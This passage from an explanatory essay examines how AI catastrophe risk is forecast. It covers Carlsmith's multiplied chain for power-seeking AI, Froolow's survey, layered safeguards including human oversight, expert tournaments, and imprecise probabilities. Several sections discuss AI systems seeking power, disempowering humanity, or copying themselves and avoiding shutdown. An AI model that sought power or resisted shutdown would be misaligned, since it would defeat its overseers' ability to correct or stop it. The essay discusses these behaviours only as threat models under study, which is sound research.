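| AI progress | Chance of the law | Risk of catastrophe with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (40% likely) | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Slow (60% likely) | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The law reduces the risk in both rows. But suppose a forecaster leaves out the speed of progress and simply asks how likely a catastrophe is if the law passes:

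- **If the law passes:** (0.24 × 10% + 0.06 × 1%) ÷ 0.30 = 8.2%
- **If it doesn't:** (0.16 × 15% + 0.54 × 2%) ÷ 0.70 = 5.0%

These two conditional forecasts are correct as probabilities, but they make the law appear to increase the risk of catastrophe. This is because the law passes mostly when AI progress is fast, and fast progress is more dangerous with or without a law. To find the law's *causal* effect, we keep the chance of fast progress at 40% and change only whether the law passes. The risk is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6% if the law always passes and 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 2% = 7.2% if it never does, so the law reduces the risk by 2.6 percentage points.

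This calculation works only if the speed of progress is the only thing that affects both the law and the risk. A frightening accident could also make a law more likely while showing that AI is more dangerous than people thought. Forecasters can add a branch for each such cause they think of, but the tree soon becomes too large to fill in carefully.

A simpler approach is for forecasters to estimate the risk if a bill passes the US Senate by one vote, and again if it fails by one vote. The world should be almost the same in both cases until the vote, so any difference between the estimates should mostly reflect the law's effect. This comparison applies only to worlds where the vote is close, and a law that barely passes may be weaker or easier to repeal than one with broad support.

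Even a well-designed conditional question is hard to grade. If a bill passes, nobody will find out what would have happened without it, so half of the forecast remains untested. Forecasters can build a record by answering many smaller questions of the same kind, such as whether a required waiting period changes the date of a company's next model. For a one-off law in a single country, the estimated effect will still depend mainly on the forecasters' reasoning about how the law works.

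## What happens when uncertain steps are multiplied into one risk figure?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a disaster by listing the things that would have to happen first and multiplying their probabilities. The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The worry is that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, because power helps with almost any goal.

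| Condition, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier conditions hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
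| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. His own estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't publish new numbers for the steps. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% would have been enough, giving 11.6%.

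Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the report, and their estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 77%. The reviewer with the highest estimate used only three steps. He gave an 85% chance that the technology would arrive by 2070, a 95% chance that alignment would then be difficult in roughly Carlsmith's sense, and a 95% chance that catastrophe would follow. He and Carlsmith disagreed only mildly about the technology's arrival, but if the systems can be built, Carlsmith's estimates imply an 8% risk and the reviewer's imply 90%. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would do little to settle their disagreement.

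### Mean risk and median risk

A forecaster may also be unsure about the probability of each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and she thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two unknown probabilities are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
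| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |

The median risk is 9% and the mean is 25%. Her probability of catastrophe is the mean. If there were 400 worlds, 100 of each kind, catastrophe would happen in about 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them, or 25%. An insurer who believed the table and charged 9% of the payout would lose money, because the payout would be due 25% of the time.

The median is useful in a different way, because it helps show what the forecaster is likely to learn. If researchers could discover the true probabilities, she would have a three in four chance of learning that the risk is 9% or less, and a one in four chance of learning that it is 81%. Suppose an expensive precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 30%. She wouldn't take it today, at 25%, but she might pay a lot for research that could show she needs it. Another forecaster, who is certain that both steps have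 a probability of 0.5, also gets 25% but has no reason to pay for that research.

The mean changes if the two steps depend on the same unknown. For example, both might be likely if alignment is hard and unlikely if it is easy. Then only the first and last rows of the table are possible, and the mean is (1% + 81%) ÷ 2 = 41%. The general rule for two steps is:

Mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

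The covariance measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.16, so the risk is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41%. If one step were likely exactly when the other was unlikely, the covariance would be −0.16 and the risk would be 9%. Uncertainty about independent steps lowers the median risk but does not change the mean.

### Froolow's survey

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the modeller Froolow argued that forecasters had overlooked the low median. He wrote the paper for a competition held by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that wanted to know if its beliefs about AI were wrong. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to cause a major change in its plans.

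Froolow searched online forums for models that split the risk into steps with probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. He then surveyed 42 readers of AI risk forums, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions assumed that AGI had been invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe. He also added a step to exclude disasters that people deliberately cause with AI.

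| Step, if the earlier steps happen | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
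| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Risk when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The groups differ most on the fifth step, whether humans could stop a misbehaving AI. This difference accounts for more than half of the gap between the two products.

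Froolow thought that multiplying averages hid the important part, so he borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were at or above 50%. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as his best single estimate.

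The low results occur because one low answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step with an answer of 100% would leave the product unchanged.

### Is the risk really 1.6%?

The 1.6% is not an ordinary mean. Froolow converted each result to odds and took their geometric mean:

Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p ÷ (1 − p)

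The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean of his results was 9.65%, about six times higher.

Geometric pooling can be a sensible way to combine forecasts from several people. It preserves the large difference between forecasts of 99% and 99.99%, and it has done well in tests against real outcomes. But Froolow describes his results as worlds we might live in, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in each. In the two-step example, geometric pooling of the four cases gives 12.5%, although the catastrophe happens in 25% of the worlds. His own results also rule out an overall risk of 1.6%, because if 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

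The comparison with Sandberg, Drexler and Ord doesn't justify the figure. They studied the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when many estimates predict a large number. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion civilisations or none. The mean would be five billion, but finding none shouldn't surprise anyone, because the chance of that is one half. The mean *number* of civilisations is misleading here, and the useful quantity is the *probability* that there are none. We calculate that probability by averaging over the two ways the coin could land. The equivalent calculation for AI catastrophe gives Froolow's 9.65%.

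Froolow accepted that people could reasonably prefer the arithmetic mean, but replied that the whole distribution matters more than any average. That's fair, since the choice of average doesn't affect his claim that most worlds have a risk below 3%. But the claim is fragile for other reasons. Low-risk worlds were no longer a majority when he used only the experts' answers, which put 35–40% of the results below 3%, or when he used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. A few extreme answers also had a large effect. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question raised the geometric figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

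Froolow's method also assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a 10% probability and a pessimist gives each 99%. The optimist's risk is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Froolow's method instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, which lowers the mean to 2.6% and the median to 0.1%. Most of these mixtures combine the optimist's view of some steps with the pessimist's view of others, which neither of them believes.

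In reply to readers, Froolow tested the effect of mixing different respondents' answers by multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead. The geometric figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. The arithmetic mean rose from about 9.7% to 17.3%, so mixing the answers had lowered the mean risk by nearly half.

Whether it was right to remove the correlation depends on why the answers go together. Someone may give high answers because she thinks alignment is very hard, which would make several steps more likely at once. In that case the correlation is part of her view, and we should keep it. Or she may just be gloomy, and then mixing her answers with other people's could remove a bias. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Respondents also gave only a single number for each step, so the spread in Froolow's results comes entirely from disagreement between 42 people. A spread of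 opinions can be a poor guide to how likely different possible worlds are, especially when the respondents chose to take part.

### Other routes to catastrophe

A chain of steps covers only one route to catastrophe. For this reason, Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also excludes catastrophes in which AI helps people misuse power.

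If there are several independent routes with risks p₁, p₂ and so on, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Three independent routes with a 5% risk each give a total risk of 14.3%. Froolow pointed out a related problem with his model, which assumes that only one AGI is ever invented. If each of 20 systems had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 64%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, and if all 20 systems are dangerous or safe for the same reason, the total could be as low as 5%. Positive correlation between separate routes lowers the total risk in the same way, although between the steps of a single route it raises the risk.

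### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who split an event into many stages tend to underestimate its probability, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". One cause is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If ten steps each have a true probability of 99%, the chance of all ten is about 90%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 90% gets about 35%, and she could lower that further just by dividing the steps again.

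Another cause is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. In the two-step example with one shared unknown, the first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, this is evidence that the unknown has its high value, and the chance of the high value rises from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a probability of:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the first step has a probability of 0.5, and the second has a probability of 0.82 once the first has happened, the chance of both is 41%. A forecaster who forgets to update on the first step uses 0.5 for the second as well and gets 25%. In Carlsmith's chain, anyone estimating the fifth condition must imagine a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, despite ample opportunity to prevent it.

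Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, but replies that a short argument can hide the number of things that have to go wrong. Someone who estimates the risk of catastrophe directly might never consider whether humans could contain the AI. Some events do require many steps, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. He also tried a version with three conditions, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence that the length of the chain made no difference, because he was used to the original six conditions and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

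Froolow's survey is a slightly better test, since it asked the same people for both the steps and the overall risk. Multiplying the average answers gave a figure about a fifth lower than the direct estimate for all respondents and a quarter lower for the experts. The gap is much larger if we multiply each person's own answers first and then pool the results geometrically, as Froolow did with the direct estimates. This gives 2.3%, compared with a direct estimate of 23.2%. However, he changed any answer of 0% to 1%, so the direct answers can't fall to zero, while the product of several low answers can be far below 1%. The survey therefore suggests that multiplying steps does produce lower estimates, but it can't show which method is closer to the truth.

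The bias can also go the other way. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers objected that he should have asked what humanity needs to do to become safe. Suppose survival requires four achievements, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The probability of survival is then 41%, so the risk of catastrophe is 59%. If she is too cautious to give high probabilities, she will now overestimate the risk. She could estimate the risk both ways and investigate any step where her answers conflict.

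### Multiplying the failures of safeguards

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne organised the problem around "survival stories", the different ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes their model and criticises it. It has four layers of safety:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
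- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** humans can reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. With T, C, A and O for the four successes, the probability of destruction is:

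P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, P(D) is 6.25%. The result is very sensitive to overall optimism. With a 10% chance of failure at each layer, P(D) is 0.01%, and with a 90% chance it is 66%.

Grossi thinks 6.25% is too low even for someone who knows nothing about the layers. Humans would probably need AI to oversee extremely powerful AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. He therefore splits oversight's original 50% chance of success equally between methods that depend on alignment and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the methods that don't depend on it can work, so oversight fails 75% of the time and P(D) rises to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of half.) When he adds a third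 kind of oversight, which depends on a ban on research, P(D) becomes 10.4%.

The dependence Grossi describes is plausible, but his numbers change with how he divides the methods. If there were ten equally likely methods of oversight and only one needed aligned AI, oversight would fail 55% of the time and P(D) would be 6.9%. The formula also uses the chance that oversight fails *after alignment has failed*, so someone who chose 50% with that in mind has no reason to adjust it again. Grossi's argument is most useful as a warning to people who estimate each layer without imagining that the earlier ones have failed, a mistake that can also distort Carlsmith's chain.

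Grossi raises a harder problem about survival stories nobody has thought of. If we add a fifth layer for all of them and give it a 50% chance of failing, P(D) falls to 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, P(D) falls to 0.4%. He concludes that there is probably no sensible number, or even range, for P(D) unless we first assume something about the unknown stories.

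That seems too strong, because unknown safeguards would probably share many weaknesses with the known ones, and four independent coin tosses are an extreme assumption. There may also be unknown ways for AI to get past several layers at once, which would raise P(D). A forecaster can reasonably widen her range in both directions to allow for such surprises.

The layers can also affect one another. Grossi suggests that money for nuclear research dried up after accidents such as Chernobyl, and that this slowed the development of safer reactors. Similarly, a ban on AI research that eventually fails could leave humans with outdated methods of oversight. If an attempted ban lowers the second layer's chance of failure from 50% to 40% but raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 70%, P(D) rises from 6.25% to 7%. The formula handles this correctly as long as the forecaster changes both numbers.

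### Can discussion narrow the gap?

If people disagree about the steps because they haven't heard each other's arguments, discussion should help. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including some at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

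| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

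The two groups hardly changed their forecasts, and many of the participants who did change theirs gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

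There is less agreement than the last row of the table suggests, because that row covers a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, and allows an extra nine centuries. But it does show that many of the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, though they expected the danger to arrive slowly.

The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. Common subjects of debate, such as the economic effects of AI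 over the next few years, were even less useful.

A 5% reduction is small, but people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that settles everything. If they had known of one, they would probably have disagreed less to begin with. Several questions together might narrow the gap more, but their effects can't simply be added because the answers are likely to be related. The study was also small, and because it recruited people from opposite ends of the debate, its gap is probably wider than that between two typical experts.

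The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, like Carlsmith's. The concerned participants gave them more weight, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for predicting the future and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group's was that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Better estimates of the individual steps won't do much to persuade someone who distrusts the whole method.

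Combining the two groups' final forecasts again requires choosing an average. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while geometric pooling gives 1.7%. The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one group is correct but has no idea which one. Geometric pooling makes more sense if each group has part of the evidence and is likely to be wrong about the rest.

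## Are these probabilities reliable enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of AI risk like the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. They give their reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

They object only to using such numbers in public policy. They do not object to forecasting as academic research, and they think it may help companies. They would also let governments use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

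According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or her own judgement backed by a good record. They argue that none of these can support a forecast of human extinction caused by AI, and that a government must be able to persuade sceptics before it limits their freedom.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

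A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is the brain-based estimate of the computing power that AGI needs. That estimate is much less reliable, and it doesn't help predict whether humans could keep control of AGI.

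Even plentiful data may not make a probability reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal discusses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Larger attacks become rarer in a regular way, and extending this trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal doesn't trust the result, because the trend would have to hold while the death toll grew another ten-million-fold. The trend's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years, and over such a long extrapolation that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

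Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many of the most important risks have no clear reference class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but officials still have to think about escalation. Estimating the odds makes them consider, for example, how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the risk. This is a good reason to keep making estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

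### Judgement without a track record

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that lasted for months, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

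Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind, which makes the spread more worrying. They also found that the participants' explanations contained the same sort of speculation as everyday conversations about superintelligent AI, and no quantitative models of how things might go wrong.

titotal suggests several reasons why sensible people end up so far apart. Someone who guesses the population of Tanzania can't be wrong by a factor of a billion, because she knows roughly how large and small countries get. Small probabilities have no such limits. People may also confuse ignorance with a moderate probability. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so give it a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modest answer is 700 times too high.

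The format of a question can have an even larger effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the *X* in "1 in *X*". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The result doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, but it is a strong reason to distrust surveys of the public. Experienced forecasters may be less affected by the format.

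Agreement between forecasters would not be very reassuring either. As titotal points out, if a respected researcher publishes a figure of 5%, others may start their own estimates from it, and it can become the moderate opinion without any new evidence.

Another problem arises when officials compare several risks and act on the largest, because the estimates with the largest upward errors tend to rank highest. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) calls this the optimizer's curse. Suppose five risks each have a true probability of 1%, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 97% chance that the highest estimate is 10%.

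Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checking past forecasts, which helps us decide whom to trust in other fields, doesn't work for rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using the Brier score, or about a hundred million using a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

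These numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions concern rare events. If both forecasters answered the same 800 or so questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the first would get the better Brier score about 95% of the time. A large tournament could ask that many questions, but they would have to be about things like earthquakes and bank failures, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting those carries over to AI. The lack of a reference class for AI is therefore a more serious obstacle than the number of forecasts needed.

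Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the bias. Their claim that scoring rules encourage high answers is weaker, because they concede in a footnote that a forecaster with a range of estimates does best by reporting the mean, which is her probability of catastrophe.

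Hickman's main reply is that the alternative to numbers is words like "negligible", which different readers interpret very differently. Others can check a number against events. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine. Their figure reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article whose headline ruled out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

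Readers can also check numerical probabilities against each other. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, though Hickman doesn't mention it. They imply a one in 100,000 chance of an attack and a catastrophe both happening, which is ten times the sceptic's total risk of catastrophe. This supports her argument, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

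Hickman therefore makes a good case that people with views about AI risk should publish numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to stop, but they want a clear explanation with every forecast. Even a consistent forecaster can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, though, and nobody would be alive to check a correct forecast of extinction, whereas the war in Ukraine tested the forecasts of Hickman's colleagues within months.

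### Who has to justify what?

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a minister bans open models, which anyone can download and modify, she owes an explanation to the companies and researchers the ban harms, and she can't give one just by citing a forecaster's unexplained figure of 5%.

The duty is especially important here because even a small chance of extinction can seem to justify drastic measures. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to make world-changing decisions when nobody can tell which figure is closer to the true risk. However, even 800,000 expected deaths would justify a lot of spending.

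In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment on AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's earlier name), that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are needless or harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies should also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

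He is right about the confident claim. Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument for it, that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure, but this is also an untested prediction. They were more cautious in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper the Knight Institute published in April 2025, where they wrote that such restrictions *might* make catastrophic risks worse and that we can't be sure whether a given policy would help or harm.

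Most of the policies in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help whatever AI turns out to be like. But one of their proposals fails Englander's test. They cautiously recommend that governments promote competition and the release of open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Despite Englander's objection, people who want restrictions still have to justify them, because someone can oppose a law on grounds of freedom without showing that it would do harm. But citizens can also ask the state to protect them from dangers that other people create, and reasonable people can reject either the belief that AI is safe or the belief that it is dangerous. Placing the whole burden of proof on those who want restrictions is therefore a contestable value judgement.

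Governments act on other risks that nobody can calculate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology asked whether officials should ignore security experts who put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in a given year at 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably distinguish this risk from the risk of misaligned AI. They call a risk *speculative* if it might really be zero and research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger from misaligned AI is speculative, whereas research can't settle whether there will be a nuclear war.

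This is a good argument for funding research, but it doesn't justify ignoring a speculative risk in the meantime. The 2% was the right figure to use until the new measurements came in. Astronomers also had seven years before the possible impact, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence about AI may arrive too late.

Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, pointed out that even an accurate figure can mislead an official who has no conditional forecasts to go with it. If we were sure to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we couldn't safely cancel the deflection programme.

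### A range instead of a number

An official who distrusts any single figure could use a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, and represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. The person can draw a conclusion when all the members agree on it.

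Suppose her range for an AI catastrophe this century is 1% to 20%. Every member of the committee thinks a catastrophe is more likely than rolling three sixes with three dice (0.5%) and less likely than a coin landing heads. They disagree about whether it is more likely than a double six (2.8%). The range doesn't mean that every value in it is equally likely, because averaging those values would give her a precise probability again, 10.5%.

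The range can also settle some policy choices. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a measure would halve its probability *p*, the expected benefit of the measure is:

*p* × ½ × 1,000 = 500*p*

This is between 5 and 100 units, so the verdict depends on the cost:

| Cost of the measure | Is it worth it? |
|---|---|
| 2 units | Yes, at every probability in the range |
| 30 units | Only if the risk is above 6% |
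| 200 units | No, at any probability in the range |

The official can sometimes tell which of two measures is better without knowing whether either is worth buying. For example, if a second measure also costs 30 units but removes 60% of the risk, it is better than the first at every probability in the range.

The most obvious difficulty is that the ends of the range are arbitrary. If we know too little to justify a precise 6%, it's hard to see how we know enough to justify a precise lower end of 1%. The choice matters because if the official lowers the bottom of her range to 0.12%, the median sceptic's figure, the benefit at that end falls to 0.6 units, and even the cheapest measure in the table is no longer clearly worthwhile. Some philosophers let the ends be vague too, but then it's also vague which choices are settled.

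New evidence can also widen the range. Suppose an accident occurs that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Multiplying the odds of catastrophe by ten raises an estimate of 1% to 9% and an estimate of 20% to 71%, so the range grows from 19 percentage points to 62.

Imprecise probabilities also allow dilation, in which a precise probability becomes a range whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose the official puts the probability of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 20%. Someone tosses a fair coin, and an oracle who knows the future reveals only whether "the coin landed heads" and "there will be an AI catastrophe" are both true or both false. If they match, the official's probability of heads goes from 50% to between 1% and 20%. If they don't match, it becomes 80% to 99%. Either way, learning something has made her belief about the coin less precise.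 Bradley defends imprecise probabilities against this objection in a doctoral thesis. One defence is that the range is appropriate, because the oracle has linked the coin to a question the official knows little about.

Evidence may also fail to narrow a range of probabilities, a problem that Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses. For example, if the range initially includes every probability strictly between 0 and 1, then for any finite amount of evidence, some of those probabilities will be too close to 0 or 1 for the evidence to move them far. An official who starts with the widest possible range to be fair to everyone may therefore never learn anything from the evidence.

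### Does acting commit you to a number?

A range of probabilities doesn't settle whether the measure that costs 30 units is worthwhile, but the official must still either adopt it or not. A Bayesian, who thinks rational beliefs are precise probabilities, can reply that the official's choice in effect commits her to a probability. She is acting as if the risk is above 6% if she adopts the measure because she expects it to be worth its cost, and below 6% if she rejects it because she doesn't.

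Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, shows how someone without a precise probability could go wrong. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%, and you know that someone will offer you two bets in quick succession:

- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A is attractive only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. Your range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so it seems reasonable to reject each bet. But if you reject both, you give up a guaranteed gain of $5. You could avoid this by always using the middle of your range, 45%, but Elga points out that you would then bet exactly like someone with a precise probability, which defeats the purpose of having a range.

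Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One natural way is to judge the bets together, since taking both is better than taking neither at every probability. This is easy when the two bets are a few seconds apart, but harder in a government where one department rejects a measure that would help if AI is dangerous and another later rejects one that would help if AI is safe.

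Making a choice also doesn't prove that someone had a precise probability in mind. If the official thought the risk was exactly 6%, she would be indifferent to the measure at a cost of 30 units, and a discount of one unit would persuade her. If her estimate is a range from 1% to 20%, she is still undecided after the discount. We also learn very little from a single choice, because adopting the measure is compatible with any risk from 6% to 20%, and rejecting it might reflect a concern for freedom instead of a low estimate of the risk.

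The Bayesian reply is most useful as a check on consistency, which doesn't require knowing the true risk. If a government rejects the 30-unit measure because it thinks the risk is too low, but pays 60 units for another measure with the same effect, no probability can justify both decisions.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't give a government a number that everyone must accept. He claims only that each rational person has a precise probability, and allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones. A minister may have to act as if the risk is above 6%, but a citizen who disagrees with her isn't necessarily irrational.

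### Meaning, accuracy and authority

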